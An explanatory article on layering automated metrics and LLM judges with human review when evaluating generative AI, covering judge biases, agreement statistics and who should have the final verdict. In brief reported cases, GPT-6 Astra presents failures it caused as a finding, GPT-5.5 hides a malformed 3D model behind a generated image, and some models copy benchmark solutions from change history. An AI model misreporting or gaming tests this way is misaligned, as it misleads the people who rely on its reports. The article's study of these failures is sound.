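# Combining automated metrics with human review in evaluating generative AI outputs

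## Automated metrics, human review and what each gets wrong

Developers evaluate the text, images or computer code that generative AI produces to compare models and to find out whether a system is fit for use. The two main methods are automated metrics and human review. An automated metric is any program that scores an output without a person, from a formula that counts shared words to a language model that acts as a judge. In human review, people judge the outputs, and one person's verdict on one output is called a human label. Automated metrics are cheap enough to run on everything a model produces, but they make systematic mistakes. Human reviewers notice much of what the metrics miss, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Many evaluations therefore use layering, in which automated scores cover many outputs and human judgement sets, checks, corrects or overrides them.

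Generated output is hard to score because it rarely has one right form. A spam filter's decision about a message is either right or wrong, but a good summary can be worded in many ways.

### Three families of automated metric

The oldest automated metrics compare an output with a reference text that a person wrote. BLEU measures the share of the output's words and short word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for very short outputs. ROUGE measures how much of the reference reappears in the output. Suppose the reference is "The clinic is closed on Monday". The output "The clinic is open on Monday" scores well because it shares five of its six words with the reference, even though it is wrong. "It does not open on Monday" is correct but shares only two of its six words. In *Text Generation*, a survey of 257 papers, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) conclude that overlap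 scores correlate weakly with human judgement, especially where a text can take many forms. Researchers still use them because they cost almost nothing and allow comparison with older work. BLEU and ROUGE were the two most common metrics in the survey's count of papers from 2017 to 2023.

Later metrics use a trained model to compute similarity. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in its sentence, and then measures how close the output's vectors are to the reference's. If a third output reads "The clinic is shut on Monday", counting matching words gives "shut" and "open" the same score, since neither is in the reference, but BERTScore can give "shut" credit for its closeness to "closed". The improvement is only partial, because opposites appear in similar sentences, so their vectors can be close too. CLIPScore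 applies the same idea to images. A model trained on captioned pictures converts the image and the prompt into vectors, and a picture made from the prompt "a bride in Kenya" scores well if its vector is close to the prompt's. Aesthetic scores predict how good people would think the image looks, without using the prompt.

The newest family of metrics uses LLM judges, which are language models that score or compare outputs against written criteria called a rubric. The evaluator might give the model the clinic's opening hours, the answer "It does not open on Monday" and a rule to pass only answers that match the hours. The model then returns "pass", perhaps with a reason, and nobody has to write a reference answer. The evaluator can also ask the model to choose between two answers or pick the good ones from a batch.

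### How people review outputs

The most common form of human review is a rating on a numerical scale, such as 1 to 5. Ratings are quick to collect, but a score of 2 does not show which sentence caused it. In pairwise comparison, the reviewer sees two outputs and picks the better one or declares a tie. In best-worst selection, the reviewer picks the best and worst outputs from a longer list. Error marking requires more work from reviewers, who highlight each faulty passage and record the fault's type or severity. Becker and colleagues describe one such scheme, Scarecrow, in which ten workers annotate every paragraph.

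The price of human review depends on whether the reviewers are crowd workers, trained annotators or a panel of experts. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria and wrote a reason for each choice. They earned $25 an hour on average and took about 12 minutes per pair, or about $5 a comparison. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons would take 2,000 hours and cost $50,000. A bare pass or fail would cost less, since most of those minutes presumably went into checking facts and writing reasons. Automated scoring costs much less than either. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) puts two LLM judge set-ups at roughly a tenth of a cent and one and a half cents per verdict, or $10 and $150 for 10,000 verdicts.

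Paying for human review does not guarantee agreement. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), three graduate-level language researchers each labelled 400 pairs of answers. The team dropped one researcher under quality rules it had fixed beforehand. The other two agreed on 66.5% of the pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Habits also differ between groups of reviewers. In PRIMEAPE, annotators declared a tie on naturalness in 2.5% of Hindi pairs and 95.1% of French pairs. The answers differed between languages, but probably not by enough to explain that gap. Reviewers also skim when they get tired.

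Because reviewers disagree, evaluators usually have several people label each output and use the majority verdict as the human label. This gives one answer per output to measure a program against. The disagreement remains, though, so "the truth" in an evaluation is often only the majority opinion of a small panel.

### Image scores against expert ratings

For *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and five other institutions collected automated scores and expert ratings for the same kind of image edits. They generated pictures of scenes from China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, then had five image models edit them five times in a row. Each instruction named something for the picture to represent, such as traditional clothing in Korea. Seventeen experts, each rating only images of their own country, scored the originals and the edits from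 rounds one, three and five for image quality and cultural representation. The survey platform flagged rushed submissions and copied reasons, which helps guard against tired reviewers.

By the fifth round, the experts' combined score had fallen by more than 40% on average, while CLIPScore had risen by 0.7%. For American scenes edited with the FLUX.1 model, the experts' score fell by more than two thirds, to 1.35 out of 5, while CLIPScore rose by 1.8%. This is probably because the editing models added stock props and colours that signal a country, which can keep an image close to the prompt's wording even if they make it less accurate.

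The aesthetic score did better, falling along with the experts' ratings and correlating with them at 0.78, against 0.42 for CLIPScore. But it often stayed between 3.0 and 3.5 for images that the experts rated near 1. The evidence is limited because each country had only two or three experts and one of the five models, Stable Diffusion 3.5, lost very little. Half of the experts' score measured image quality, so some of the fall must reflect visual damage from repeated editing, which an aesthetic score can detect. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that a score can stay flat during a large loss than it does about how much of that loss was cultural.

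### Biases of LLM judges

An LLM judge can take far more into account than CLIPScore does, but it has its own biases. The most awkward for anyone comparing models is a preference for the judge's own output. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight 2026 models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers with the names hidden. Because a judge's own answer may really be the best, the researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight judges placed their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average and by nearly three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the names did not remove the bias, and showing them made it slightly smaller.

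That comparison uses other models as the standard, and the physicians' own review was incomplete, so the rankings alone cannot prove which judge was wrong. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, come closer to proof by using criteria that a program can verify. When an output had failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark it as met if the output was their own. Awuni and colleagues found that judges also favored answers from their own model family, with extra support of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points in four older open-weight families. Much of this effect seems to come from familiarity, because it shrank by 61% once they accounted for how predictable the judge model found each text. However, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*,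 found no sign of self-preference in the one model they used as both writer and judge.

The evidence on length is more divided. Zarei and colleagues had four LLM judges compare summaries of newspaper science articles, and the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. The figure fell to 57% when every summary was held to about a tenth of its article's length. In the medical rankings, doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places out of eight. A longer answer may deserve to win because it contains more, so these figures don't measure bias alone. Soumik tried to isolate the bias with expanded answers that an impartial judge should score as a tie. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred the longer version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one. Mikhailov and colleagues compared twelve judges with human annotators, and ten of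 the judges chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did.

The largest of these studies, however, found almost no length bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of chat questions, and found a correlation between length and verdict below 0.011 for every judge, compared with about 0.25 for the uncontrolled newspaper summaries. Norman and colleagues used a single rubric and switched off the models' built-in reasoning, and they warn against generalising. Length bias evidently depends on the judge and the task, so evaluators have to measure it for the judge they use.

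Evaluators can detect position bias by showing a judge the same two outputs in both orders. In the summary experiments, swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Those summaries were nearly equal in quality, and the judges had to name a winner. Soumik gave judges two identical answers, allowed ties, and found almost no position bias. Both results make sense if position mostly decides cases that are too close to call. Zarei and colleagues' remedy also supports this explanation. They added an "equal" option and had the judge work through each criterion first, which cut the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%. Weaker judges can still do badly. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the small model Qwen 3 8B chose the output in one position about 69% of the time, yet gave almost exactly the same verdicts when they repeated the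 test, so consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

Judges' preference for formatting gets less attention than it should. Soumik found that four of five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On a subset of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges that score images also show the older problems of position, length and self-preference effects, with length having a stronger effect than position.

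### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

Counting how often an automated judge's verdicts match human labels can make the judge look better than it is. In PRIMEAPE, the best judge matched people 68.8% of the time, but always guessing the most common human answer would have scored 66.0%. Measuring agreement separately for good and bad outputs is more informative.

Suppose a model has written 10,000 answers to customers' questions, and a human panel would find 8,000 of them acceptable if it read them all. An LLM judge passes or fails each answer. Its sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes, here 0.95. Its specificity is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails, here 0.60. (Some papers call sensitivity "recall", but papers that count defects use "recall" for specificity.) The judge therefore passes 7,600 acceptable answers and 800 unacceptable ones, and fails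 400 acceptable answers and 1,200 unacceptable ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 7,600 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Unacceptable | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Total | 8,400 | 1,600 | 10,000 |

The 400 acceptable answers that the judge fails are false alarms, and the 800 unacceptable ones that it passes are missed defects. Because the missed defects outnumber the false alarms, the judge passes 84% of the answers when only 80% are acceptable. Collecting more answers of the same kind, even a million, would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate at 84%. The judge's raw agreement with the panel is nonetheless high, at 88%.

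Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. The judge above has a J of 0.55. A judge that passed everything would agree with the panel 80% of the time in this example, but its J would be 0 because its sensitivity would be 1 and its specificity 0.

J also determines how much of a real change appears in the scores. If *p* is the true share of acceptable answers, the share that the judge passes is

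0.95 × *p* + 0.40 × (1 − *p*) = 0.40 + 0.55 × *p*.

The multiplier of *p* is J. If the developer improves the model so that 90% of its answers are acceptable, up from 80%, the judge's figure rises from 84% to 89.5%, so a gain of ten points appears as a gain of 5.5.

That calculation assumes the judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next, and the biases above make that doubtful. A rival model from the judge's own family might also produce 8,000 acceptable answers in 10,000. If familiarity lowers the judge's specificity to 0.50 on the rival's answers, the judge passes 8,600 of them, and the rival leads by two percentage points without being any better.

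### Four ways of combining them

People can write the rubric that an automated judge applies. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked blind and low-vision people in Britain how a picture of a guide cane should look. People can also label a sample of the outputs, which the evaluator uses to estimate how far the judge's average, such as 84%, is off and correct it. They can review only selected outputs, typically those that the judge fails or scores with little confidence, and accept the automated score for the rest. Or they can rule on every output themselves after seeing the judge's score.

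## Deciding which layer has the last word

All four arrangements need a rule for disagreement. If the judge passes an answer and a reviewer fails it, one verdict has to stand, and the layer that supplies it has the last word. The common view is that people should have it. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, call for human judgement in evaluation and treat automated methods as the way to extend it to more of a model's abilities. Some reasons for putting people first are stronger than others, and several justify much less human reading than they seem to. The best choice of layer may also depend on whether the evaluator wants a verdict on each output or one figure for the whole system.

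### Coverage and depth

The most familiar argument is that programs can score every output while people can examine only a few closely, so human review should correct the automated scores. Coverage matters less than it seems for an overall figure. In the example of 10,000 customer-service answers, the judge scored every answer and came out four points too high. A panel that labelled only 100 answers, picked at random, would typically also miss by about four points, since the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. With 400 labels, the typical error falls to two points. Coverage matters far more for finding individual unacceptable outputs. By labelling 400 answers, the panel would find about 80 of the 2,000 unacceptable ones, whereas the judge catches 1,200.

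The value of depth is harder to quantify. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. In October 2026 it also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from graphic design to planning research. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had about the context a new employee would get and one attempt per task. Epoch scored each model by the share of rubric items its work met, using the same rubric it would apply to an employee. The group published new results in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the index.

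*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in the October round, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A benchmark could miss this kind of error, because a program that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a result would have passed the work.

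These results are weaker evidence for human grading than they first appear, because Epoch's comparison changes the tasks as well as the grader. Two models can have similar averages and be good at different things. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall on the index itself but trailed it by three on software. A model's performance can also vary across professional work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, but call it bad at software engineering. The top models may therefore have failed to meet Epoch's standard partly because of the kind of work Epoch does, and 11 tasks is a small sample.

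In a cleaner comparison, people and a program grade the same work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, and human evaluators decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace those evaluators with an LLM judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. The researchers set the judge's pass threshold so that its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%, then applied the judge to two newer models.

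| Model | Human evaluators | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three, but it ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. It was less reliable on the size of the differences. People accepted a third more of Opus 4.8's projects than of GPT-5.5's, while the judge scored the two almost equally. Evaluators could reasonably use this judge to decide whether a new model beats a much older one, but not whether the new model's work is good enough to sell.

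The Center for AI Safety blames the automated judge's errors on shallow inspection. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude, malformed 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture it had made using an image generator. To detect the fake, the judge had to open the 3D file and inspect its geometry, but it could not operate the software reliably enough to do so. Human review has an advantage here only if the reviewers open the file.

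### Errors that more scores do not remove

Members of a panel also make mistakes, but theirs partly cancel out, while a judge tends to repeat its own. Collecting more of the judge's scores can therefore make a false result look reliable. In the earlier example, a rival model from the judge's own family scored 86% against 84% without being any better. With 1,000 answers from each model, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.1 points, so a careful reader would attribute the two-point lead to chance. With 10,000 from each, the margin shrinks to about one point and the lead looks real.

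Researchers make this mistake when they show that a judge agrees well with people and then run significance tests on its raw scores. Arawjo (2026) simulated this practice in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and found that, for many common measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement between people and the judge was "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias shows up as a clear difference when the judge's scores contain little random noise. Arawjo recommends correcting the results with a small set of human labels. Systematic error is therefore a strong reason to give people the last word on the overall figure, but correcting it doesn't require them to read every output.

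Tests for computer code can also have this problem, even though they run the code instead of relying on an impression of it. One example is SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard coding benchmark. In each of its 500 tasks, a model must fix a real problem in an open-source project, and hidden tests determine whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

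The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one pylint task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions. A programmer who fixed the problem correctly but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify. One sympy task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Rerunning such tests gives the same wrong result, so even 64 attempts could not reveal the flaw.

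The auditors picked tasks that a model kept failing, so the 59.4% applies only to those tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI has an interest in finding that the tests its models fail are unfair, although it also published evidence against its own models in the audit. Anyone can check the pylint and sympy examples without trusting OpenAI by comparing the tests with the task descriptions.

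### False alarms and missed defects

A raw count of errors treats a false alarm and a missed defect as equally bad, which they rarely are. If a shop's judge blocks a good answer, an employee has to write another, but a customer may end up in hospital if it lets through a wrong answer about an allergy.

In the customer-service example, the judge failed 1,600 answers, of which 400 were acceptable, and passed 8,400, of which 800 were unacceptable. If human reviewers are always right, checking all the failures takes four reviews for each false alarm corrected, and checking all the passes takes 10.5 reviews for each missed defect found. People should therefore have the last word on failures if a false alarm costs more than four reviews, and on passes if a missed defect costs more than 10.5 reviews. Many arrangements send only the judge's failures to people, which requires fewer reviews but would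 leave all 800 missed defects in place here.

If missed defects do more harm than false alarms, evaluators could make the automated judge stricter without adding any reviewers. This would reduce missed defects and increase false alarms. A person would still have to decide how many blocked answers are acceptable to prevent one allergic reaction. People should therefore set this tradeoff, but whether they should also read the outputs depends on how much a review costs.

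### Scores that developers aim at

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. A model's score can rise because the model got better at the task or because it got better at the test, and the score alone doesn't show which.

SWE-bench Verified had faulty tests, and models had also seen some of its tasks in training. Every leading model that OpenAI's auditors tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their original solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. Tests that reject correct answers therefore favor models that have seen the original fix, because those models can supply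 the names the tests require.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The technology news site The Decoder reports that some models had copied the correct solution from a project's change history, and that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index for that reason. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

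Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* that the problem reaches well beyond benchmarks. They collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which AI systems did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. In one, code generators with high test scores produced security vulnerabilities in nearly 40% of their solutions. The cases show that a system can score well and still have serious faults, but they don't show how often this happens, because Mondal and Bhardwaj set out to document such failures. Not all of the cases involve developers optimizing for a score.

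Tuning can also happen inside an evaluation. When the Center for AI Safety tested its newer models, a separate critic agent reviewed each piece of work, and the model revised it until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. This improved the work, but it may also have led the models to fix only the flaws an AI reviewer detects, which could partly explain the LLM judge's generous scores.

Human review is also vulnerable to this. A model trained on reviewers' approval will learn to win approval, whether or not it deserves it. Evaluators can protect an evaluation by keeping part of it away from the people and programs that tune the system. Human reviewers can provide that separate part, and they can also notice tricks that the rubric doesn't cover. A secret set of automated tests, used rarely, gives some of the same protection for less money.

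### Someone who answers for the verdict

A developer who ships a harmful system because an LLM judge approved it is still responsible, since a program can't answer to an injured customer or pay compensation. Asking the judge to explain its verdict doesn't make it accountable. Mondal and Bhardwaj point out that a model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer. They therefore want outside auditors to check whether a system followed proper procedure. International AI principles, discussed in a later section, also call for human accountability.

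Accountability is the strongest argument for giving humans the final say, but it gives little reason to have them read every output. The head of a medical laboratory answers for thousands of blood tests without looking at each sample, by choosing the machine, checking its error rates and stopping it when those rates drift. An evaluator can answer for an LLM judge in the same way. OpenAI's retraction is an example, since somebody had to decide that the benchmark's scores no longer deserved trust. Making a reviewer sign off every output can even weaken accountability. A reviewer with ten seconds per answer will mostly approve what the judge has approved, especially since seeing a score can sway the reviewer, and the signature then hides the fact that nobody checked.

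### When people are the weaker layer

Giving people the last word improves the verdicts only if their corrections are right more often than they are wrong. The judge in the customer-service example agrees with the full panel on 88% of answers. If a single reviewer agrees with the panel on 80% and overrules the judge whenever the two disagree, paying for the review lowers the final verdicts' agreement with the panel from 88% to 80%.

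Such reviewers are plausible, since two trained language researchers in Awuni and colleagues' study agreed on only two thirds of their pairs. LLM judges sometimes do better than the people an evaluator can afford to hire. Arawjo cites a study by Kumar and colleagues in which LLMs judged empathy in text chats better than crowd workers did. Even experts may have only a small lead over automated graders. The Center for AI Safety notes that the automated grader for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, agreed with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

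These results are strong evidence against giving any available person a veto, but weaker evidence against using human judgement as the standard. To show that an automated judge recognises empathy better than crowd workers do, researchers need to score both against a reference, and for empathy that reference has to come from people, presumably more skilled ones. Agreement rates can also hide whether errors are random or lean in one direction. Five percentage points of extra disagreement do little harm if they fall at random, but a great deal if they all favour one developer's models.

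Expert panels also miss flawed tasks. Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions, yet at least 82 of the 500 tasks that remained were flawed. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI combined automated and human review. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and these were then reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks. Five engineers per task, who formed their own opinion before reading the automated analysis, found 249. The engineers were stricter, particularly about tests that accepted incomplete fixes. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the filter's result was in effect final for more than half of the benchmark.

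The strongest objection to giving humans the last word is that reviewers can't understand some outputs. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, describes TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day, but physicists in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at under $3 a problem. The evaluators had a way to verify those answers. Without one, a reviewer from the wrong branch of physics who disagreed with the model would probably be mistaken. An evaluator can respond by hiring better experts or by splitting the work into steps that people can check. Where neither is possible, a human veto doesn't provide a meaningful check.

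### Exact checkers

The usual order reverses when a program can establish with certainty that an output meets the requirement. The clearest case is mathematics, where a proof can be written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November 2026, physicists whom OpenAI had chosen affirmed the Lean version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of elementary particles. The 1,147-page written proof remained unpublished, according to *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026).

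The checker cannot determine whether the proved statement is the one that mathematicians care about. For example, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes would become trivial if someone carelessly defined "prime" to mean "odd", because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof because it is valid, even though it proves the wrong statement. People therefore have to read the final statement, the definitions behind it and the list of assumptions, which are usually a small part of a long proof. If a mathematician doubts a step in between but can find no fault in the checker, the mathematician should defer to the checker.

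The computer had checked the logic of the Yang–Mills proof, so the physicists' job was presumably to confirm that the formal statement matched the physics. Their verdict would carry more weight if someone other than OpenAI had chosen them.

Few checks are exact in this sense. The tests in SWE-bench also run without error, but a patch can pass them without fixing the problem. Before giving a program the last word, an evaluator has to ask whether a bad output could pass or a good one could fail. Neither can happen with Lean once people have confirmed the statement, but at least one can happen with most code tests.

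### Choosing an arrangement

It is best to consider first whether an exact check exists, because that can make the other considerations irrelevant. The reviewers' skill is next, because paying for corrections that make the verdicts worse is pointless. Reading the outputs is then worthwhile if an error costs enough relative to a review, and feasible if there are few enough outputs.

| Situation | Last word on each output | Role of the other layer |
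|---|---|---|
| An exact check covers the whole requirement | The checker | People confirm that it checks the right thing |
| Skilled reviewers can read everything, and errors are costly | People | Automated scores point to likely faults |
| Errors are costly, but there is too much to read | People on selected outputs, the automated metric on the rest | People also label a random sample of the rest |
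| Errors cost less than the reviews needed to find them | The automated metric | People label a random sample and correct the overall figure |
| Reviewers lack the skill to judge the outputs | Whichever layer makes fewer costly errors on cases with known answers | Experts check whatever parts they can |

Suppose a furniture shop's system produces the 10,000 customer-service answers every day. At a minute each, reading them would take 167 hours. No exact check exists, although any trained employee can recognise a bad answer. A review costs $1, a wrong answer usually leads to a second call that costs $3, and a blocked answer costs $2 to rewrite. The $3 is below the $10.50 threshold for wrong answers and the $2 is below the $4 threshold for blocked ones, so the judge should have the last word on individual answers. It should not have the last word on the system's overall performance, because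 it would report 84% when the true figure is 80%. A few hundred human labels on randomly chosen answers can correct that. An employee should also approve every answer about whether a wardrobe needs fixing to the wall before it goes out, because a mistake could injure a child.

By contrast, in a hospital ward that uses a model to draft 40 discharge letters a day, the doctor who treated the patient should have the last word on every letter and enough time to read it. One wrong dose can do enough harm to justify reviewing them all, and the doctor is better placed than any program to spot a missing diagnosis. An LLM judge can still help by marking sentences that don't match the patient's records. The exception to the doctor's final say is the dose, which a program can check exactly against the hospital's prescribing system. If the two differ, the program should block the letter until someone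 corrects the letter or the prescription, even if the doctor is sure the letter is fine.

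## Setting the human standard and keeping the automated scorer in line with it

The furniture shop can let its LLM judge score individual answers only because it knows the judge's error rates. The shop measures those rates on a calibration set, which is a group of outputs that have both a human label and an automated score. To build one, the evaluator writes a rubric, has people label examples and explain their labels, and checks how much they agree. The evaluator then tunes the judge on some of the labels, tests it on the rest, and repeats the test once the judge is in use. The order matters because early mistakes affect later steps. For example, if raters interpret the rubric differently, the judge has no clear standard to match.

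### Writing the rubric

People often discover their criteria only while grading. The shop might start by passing any answer that is correct and polite, until a rater finds one that sends the customer to a competitor. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a catch-22 in which participants needed criteria to grade outputs but had to grade outputs to work out their criteria. It calls the resulting changes "criteria drift". One participant gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Evaluators can avoid mixing old and new standards by treating the first batch as practice and relabelling it once the rubric stops changing.

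Drift doesn't always improve a rubric. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that some concerns became less common once people started reviewing outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. If the shop's practice batch covered only deliveries, the rubric might omit safety, so the batch should include every kind of question the system receives.

A rubric that works for people may need changes before an automated judge can use it. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared two models' grades for student essays with human raters' grades. Adding context and representative examples, and asking about each criterion separately, generally raised agreement, while complex criteria tended to lower it. On one essay task, these edits raised GPT-4o's agreement with people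 about the quality of ideas from 0.47 to 0.55 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters put the essays in the same order. The edits did not improve Llama 3.1 70B's agreement on ideas and slightly lowered its agreement on word choice. Both models are old, but their different results are a good reason to retest a rubric whenever the judge changes.

Newer evidence supports checking one criterion at a time. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 an answer that encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. The model found a violation when it checked only the rule on regulated advice, but none when it checked a long set of rules that included that one. Every model they tested became less consistent as the set grew, almost always by becoming more lenient. A team with twelve criteria should probably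 pay to check each one separately, or at least those that concern safety.

### Labelling examples with reasons

Even a careful rubric leaves out much of what experienced raters know. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that automated judges came closest to human raters when the rubric described something visible in the text. The judges agreed less with them when a grade depended on outside knowledge, such as how learners of English usually write. The judges may also have been reluctant to give top grades, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

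A few labelled examples can supply some of this missing knowledge. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tests programs that grade passages by their relevance to a search topic. Sixteen human labels per topic raised agreement with the human assessors by 0.10 to 0.17 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that handles several raters and graded scales. More than half the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. Labelling a keyword search's top three passages changed agreement by 0.03 at most. Evaluators should therefore choose examples that show where one grade ends and the next begins.

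Raters should also write down why an output failed. Two employees might both fail an answer about a sofa, one because the price looks wrong and the other because the tone is rude. Their labels would agree even though they applied different standards, and the evaluator could not tell from the labels alone.

### Measuring agreement among raters

Before comparing a judge with people, the evaluator has to know how well people agree with each other. Suppose two of the shop's employees label the same 100 answers.

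| | Employee B passes | Employee B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Employee A passes | 75 | 5 |
| Employee A fails | 5 | 15 |

They agree on 90 answers, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each employee passes 80% of the answers. If they chose at random at that rate, both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both would fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the raters achieve:

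κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69.

The shop's judge agrees with the full panel on 88% of answers. The judge passes 84% and the panel passes 80%, so chance agreement is 0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.704, and kappa is 0.59. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study where kappa was the same but raw agreement was only 80%, so raw percentages from different tasks are hard to compare.

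Whether a kappa of 0.59 is good enough depends partly on how well people agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judge's kappa with the ten kappas between pairs of its five experts. By this method, the shop's judge falls short of the employees, whose kappa with each other is 0.69. The comparison slightly favors the judge, because a panel's majority is steadier than one employee and so easier to agree with. It would be fairer to score both the judge and a single person against the majority of a separate group.

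*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested how well LLM judges find faulty items in BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. The judges agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But only 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, so a program that flagged nothing would have agreed about 94.5% of the time. The LLM judges found between 9% and 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47%.

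Kappa corrects for this kind of inflated agreement, but it becomes unstable when one label is very rare. Suppose the two employees each fail two of the same 100 answers, with no overlap. They agree on 96% of the answers, but the agreement expected by chance is 96.08%, so kappa is −0.02. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, one judge's kappa was 0.85 for improper file reading but −0.01 and −0.02 for two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred.

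*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason and reports alternatives such as PABAK, which for two labels is twice the raw agreement minus one. The two employees would score 0.92. That score is too high, because they never agreed on which answer was bad, and a judge that passed everything would score 0.96 against either of them. No statistic can show whether anyone can spot bad answers from a sample that contains only two, so the evaluator needs to label more failures.

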